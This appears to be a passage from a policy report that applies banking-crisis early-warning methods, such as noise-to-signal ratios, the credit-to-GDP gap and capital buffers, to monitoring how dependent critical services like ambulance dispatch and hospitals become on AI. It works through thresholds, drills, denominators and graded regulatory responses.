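The ratio is about 1 for an indicator that signals at random and 0 for a perfect one. The researchers try many thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest ratio.

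The best-known indicator for banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap, which Borio and Drehmann assessed in 2009. It measures how far a country's private debt, as a percentage of GDP, has risen above its long-run trend. A very strict warning threshold can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still miss most crises, so Borio and Drehmann considered only thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises.

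In an updated test in 2018, Aldasoro and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 percentage points worked best. The gap had crossed it in the three years before 80% of 30 crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.26. As a rule of thumb, a crisis followed about half of the crossings. Some of the crossings counted as false alarms were early warnings, because the gap often crosses the threshold five to seven years before a crisis.

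This is a good record, but 30 crises is a small sample, and many of them shared a cause. Of the 19 crises for which the researchers had data on every indicator they compared, 12 were part of the global financial crisis.

A past boom can also distort the trend for years after the crash, because the trend's calculation gives heavy weight to data up to ten years old (Karagedikli and Rummel, 2024, *Weighing up the Credit-to-GDP Gap*). In mid-2017, Spain's debt was 51 percentage points of GDP below its trend. If the trend had not changed, debt could have grown by about 60% of GDP before the indicator gave a warning.

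### How the signals approach did on new data

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well the signals approach would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995 and applied them to 460 later monthly observations from 23 countries. A crisis followed within 24 months of 122 of these observations.

An alarm meant that the model put the chance of a crisis above 25%. A crisis followed 31 of the 83 alarms (37%), and the other 52 were false. The model caught only 25% of the pre-crisis observations. It was still better than guessing, since a crisis followed only 24% of the observations without an alarm. Two rival models gave no useful forecasts. Edison is more favourable in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, where she found that an extended version of the signals approach anticipated some of the 1997–98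 crises fairly well, though it had several weaknesses.

Berg and Pattillo point out that when researchers test many indicators against a few crises, some will fit by luck. The causes of crises can also change. Many analysts blamed the Asian crisis on weak bank supervision, which the older models didn't include. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, because it changes quickly and researchers have far fewer failures to study.

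### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a regulator checks 25 sectors every quarter for ten years, and 10 of those 1,000 checks precede a serious failure. An indicator that flags 80% of those 10 and 10% of the other 990 would give 8 correct warnings and 99 false alarms.

| | Serious failure follows | No serious failure follows | Total |
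|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms, or 7.5%, are right. Yet the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, less than half that of the credit-to-GDP gap. The following formula shows why:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of failure before the alarm ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

The noise-to-signal ratio here is (10 ÷ 990) ÷ 0.125, or about 0.08. The currency model that Berg and Pattillo tested had a much worse ratio, about 0.6, but 37% of its alarms were right because more than a quarter of the observations preceded a crisis.

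The alarms are still useful. An alarm raises the estimated chance of a serious failure from 1% to 7.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.2%. The regulator would receive fewer than three alarms a quarter, so it could investigate them all.

A stricter threshold might catch 60% of the failures and wrongly flag only 2% of the other quarters. It would give about 26 alarms, 6 of them correct, but miss four failures instead of two. The choice depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. In *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, O'Brien and Wosser select indicators partly with a "usefulness" measure that takes this comparison into account. For ambulance dispatch, a regulator should probably accept dozens of unnecessary checks to avoid one missed failure.

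### Setting thresholds without past failures

The 80% and 10% in this example are invented, because nobody can yet measure such rates for AI. Stein wrote in March 2026 that the structural risks of AI agents, such as many agents destabilising a critical sector by acting at once, were mostly theoretical and had not yet happened. AI services have had many outages, but none appears to have stopped a critical function across a whole country for long.

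A record without serious failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A regulator that has watched 12 functions for four years has 192 quarterly observations. If each function had a 1.5% chance of failing every quarter, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious failures in that time. Even ten failures would be too few to judge an indicator precisely. If it caught eight of them, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

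Regulators therefore need thresholds that don't come from past disasters. The best starting point is the longest interruption a service can tolerate. Suppose the dispatch centre receives 60 calls an hour on a Saturday night and must handle at least 80% of them, or 48. If a dispatcher working by hand can take six calls an hour, the centre needs eight trained people. They must already be on duty, because the centre can tolerate only ten minutes of interruption.

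Eight trained people is therefore the minimum, and the warning has to come before the centre reaches it. The centre has been losing one trained person a quarter, so it will fall from nine to seven in six months. A warning at ten would have come last quarter, nine months before the centre becomes unsafe, which is enough time for the six-month training. A warning at eight would leave only three months.

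A regulator could also set a limit on the rate of change, for example by asking questions whenever fallback capacity falls by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Such a limit can detect trouble while a function is still above its minimum level. It can't replace the minimum, though, because it would miss a centre that lost its last manual dispatcher three years ago and has depended completely on AI ever since.

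Near misses happen more often than disasters and so provide data sooner. For the dispatch centre, a near miss could be any AI outage from which the centre took more than eight of its ten minutes to recover. The definition should be this precise because otherwise cautious centres will report every slow answer and careless ones will report nothing.

Scenarios can cover events that have never happened, such as a model provider shutting down for five days or, in an example from Stein, agents flooding emergency phone lines. The regulator calculates how much service would go unmet in each scenario and sets the threshold where that amount becomes unacceptable. But people tend to choose scenarios they can easily imagine. Similarly, Berg and Pattillo point out that policymakers often respond to the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis.

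Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps, such as how likely a five-day shutdown is. Experts should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, so that one confident person doesn't sway the rest. They should also give probabilities for outcomes that will soon be known, such as how many hospitals will fail a drill next year. The regulator can then see whose estimates deserve more weight.

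### Using failed drills in place of disasters

Drills can supply the missing events. If 240 hospitals each run one this year and 60 fail, the regulator can apply the signals approach, counting each failed drill as a crisis. It might find that hospitals failed far more often when fewer than a quarter of their night staff had recently worked without AI. To avoid the problem that Berg and Pattillo describe, it should set the threshold using half the hospitals and test it on the other half. The results would show only which indicators predict dependence, not how often the AI will fail.

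Drills also help when policymakers heed a warning and prevent the crisis, which makes the warning look wrong afterwards. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* attributes this paradox to Bussière, who called it an "impossibility theorem". A dispatch centre that trains five more people after an alarm may never have a serious failure, and critics could count the alarm as false. If the centre had failed a drill before the training and passed one after it, the regulator could show that the alarm was justified.

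Warnings can also cause the crises they predict, for example when investors sell a currency because a model's results suggest it is in danger. The closest equivalent for AI is probably customers moving their money out of a bank after reading that it can't process payments by hand. This is another reason for the regulator to publish a weakness only after the bank has fixed it.

### The denominator problem

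Counts of near misses and other incidents mean little without a measure of how often they could have happened. Santoro explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that if reported harms from AI double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or deployment may have doubled. Regulators of self-driving cars can divide crashes by miles driven, but most other uses of AI have no such figure.

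Santoro describes three possible denominators for healthcare. Suppose a hospital records 12 harmful events in a month among patients whose care involved AI.

| Denominator | Number in the month | Harmful events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, including those nobody sees | 600,000 | 0.02 |
| Clinical decisions in which staff responded to an AI recommendation | 40,000 | 0.3 |
| Patient encounters in which any AI was active | 8,000 | 1.5 |

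Outputs are a poor denominator for a harm rate because their number, like that of tool calls, can double after a software update. Patient encounters are the easiest to estimate but give trivial uses of AI the same weight as decisive ones. Clinical decisions seem best for detecting wrong answers, though Santoro notes that most patient records don't yet show which decisions involved AI. None of the three rates shows whether AI caused the harm, and a rise could come from better reporting.

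A measure of dependence should divide near misses by the number of AI outages. If a dispatch centre had six near misses in 60 outages last year and six in 20 this year, the share of outages that nearly caused harm has risen from 10% to 30%. If the centre also used AI for more calls this year, a regulator that divided near misses by AI-assisted calls might conclude that it had become safer.

### Combining indicators without hiding the worst case

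Officials often want one number for a whole country, but an average can hide the function that matters most. Suppose nine of ten critical functions could each maintain 95% of their output without AI, while the tenth, ambulance dispatch, could maintain only 40%. The average is 89.5%. A year later, the nine have improved to 98% and dispatch has fallen to 20%, which raises the average to 90.2%. Anyone following the average would think the country had become slightly more resilient, although dispatch had lost half its fallback capacity.

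Giving dispatch a larger weight would help, but somebody would have to choose the weight. Gandhi and colleagues note that weighting is especially hard when there are few past shocks to learn from, and they did not attempt an overall score in their trial on Australia.

A rule can avoid the problem by testing each function separately. The regulator could flag any function that meets both of these conditions:

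- It can tolerate an interruption of less than one day.
- Its fallback capacity at that limit is below the lowest acceptable level.

Dispatch would trigger an alarm in both years, whatever happened to the other nine functions. If an organisation has never tested a function's fallback, the regulator should treat the fallback's capacity as low until a drill shows otherwise. This rule would produce many alarms in the first year, but organisations could clear most of the false ones by running a drill.

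Banking research supports rules with two conditions. Aldasoro and colleagues tested the share of income that households and companies spend on debt payments as a warning of banking crises, and found a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22. The ratio fell to 0.12 when they also required house prices to have been far above trend at some point in the previous three years. They looked back three years because house prices often cool before a crisis, so requiring both signals at once would have ended the warning as the danger grew.

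AI use could follow the same pattern. A claims office's use may grow quickly, then level off once the AI handles nearly every claim. The office might cut staff only after that. A rule that required rapid growth and low fallback in the same quarter could miss the office, so the regulator should ask whether use has grown rapidly at any time in the past three years.

Rules for single functions can also miss a danger that several organisations share. Twenty hospitals might each pass because they plan to bring in temporary staff during an outage. If they all use the same model and the same staffing agency, most of them would find no one available. The regulator needs a separate rule for shared suppliers, including those that provide the backup.

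### Matching the response to the warning

Aldasoro and colleagues use two thresholds for the credit-to-GDP gap. An amber threshold of 4 percentage points would have caught at least 90% of past crises, and a red threshold of 9 points would have caught at least two thirds. The amber threshold gives more false alarms, so it makes sense to attach only modest responses to it. A regulator of AI dependence could use four levels.

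| Warning | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work has risen sharply | Reports every quarter instead of every year | A few hours of staff time |
| Trained staff are close to the minimum, or the fallback is untested | A drill at a time the regulator chooses | Overtime and some delays |
| The organisation fails the drill | A second supplier, which it must test at a busy time | Fees and more complicated software |
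| It still can't meet the minimum by the agreed date | A limit on further reliance | Lost savings, and possibly worse service |

Going through the levels in order can save a lot of money. Suppose that, for the 107 alarms discussed earlier, a temporary contract with a second supplier costs $2 million and would prevent $12 million of harm if a failure was coming. A drill costs $50,000, detects 90% of the real dangers, and wrongly fails 10% of the other functions.

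| | Second supplier after every alarm | Second supplier only after a failed drill |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 107 | 17 |
| Share of contracts that were necessary | 7.5% | 42% |
| Cost of contracts | $214 million | $34 million |
| Cost of drills | None | $5 million |
| Harm prevented | $96 million | $86 million |
| Net result | $118 million loss | $47 million gain |

The drills let slightly more harm through but turn a large loss into a gain. This result depends on the drill and the first indicator making different mistakes. If managers can both inflate the list of trained staff and choose the date of the drill, the drill adds much less.

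The limit on further reliance needs the most care, because after a false alarm it could stop a hospital from extending a system that makes fewer mistakes than tired staff do. A better limit would usually let the hospital keep using and even extend the AI, but not cut trained staff or retire a manual procedure without first passing a drill. The hospital would lose some savings, but patients would still benefit from the AI.

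False alarms also do harm beyond the money spent on them, because a hospital that has gone through three unnecessary drills may not take the fourth seriously. The regulator can reduce this risk by explaining what triggered each alarm and returning the hospital to normal reporting as soon as it passes.

### Protection before any warning

Bank regulators have partly stopped waiting for warnings before they act. After the 2008 crisis, many countries adopted the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and regulators release in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. Regulators typically required it only once the credit-to-GDP gap indicated excessive borrowing. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025) reports that about 85 jurisdictions had a framework for the buffer, but only 17 had set it above zero when COVID-19 arrived.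 The pandemic did not result from a credit boom, so even a perfect indicator of credit booms would not have predicted it.

By January 2025, 17 European jurisdictions had begun requiring some of this capital even when risks looked normal, according to ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025). They did so partly because identifying risks is slow and uncertain, and because building the buffer gradually costs less. Miettinen and Nier add that regulators no longer have to prove a crisis is coming before they can act.

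The equivalent for AI would be a minimum fallback capacity for every critical function from the day it starts using AI. This would cost least at that point, because the people who know the work are still there. A dispatch centre would have to keep eight trained people on its Saturday night shift whether or not any indicator had moved. Bank capital keeps its value in reserve, but dispatchers who never work by hand may get slower at it, so the centre would also have to give them regular practice.
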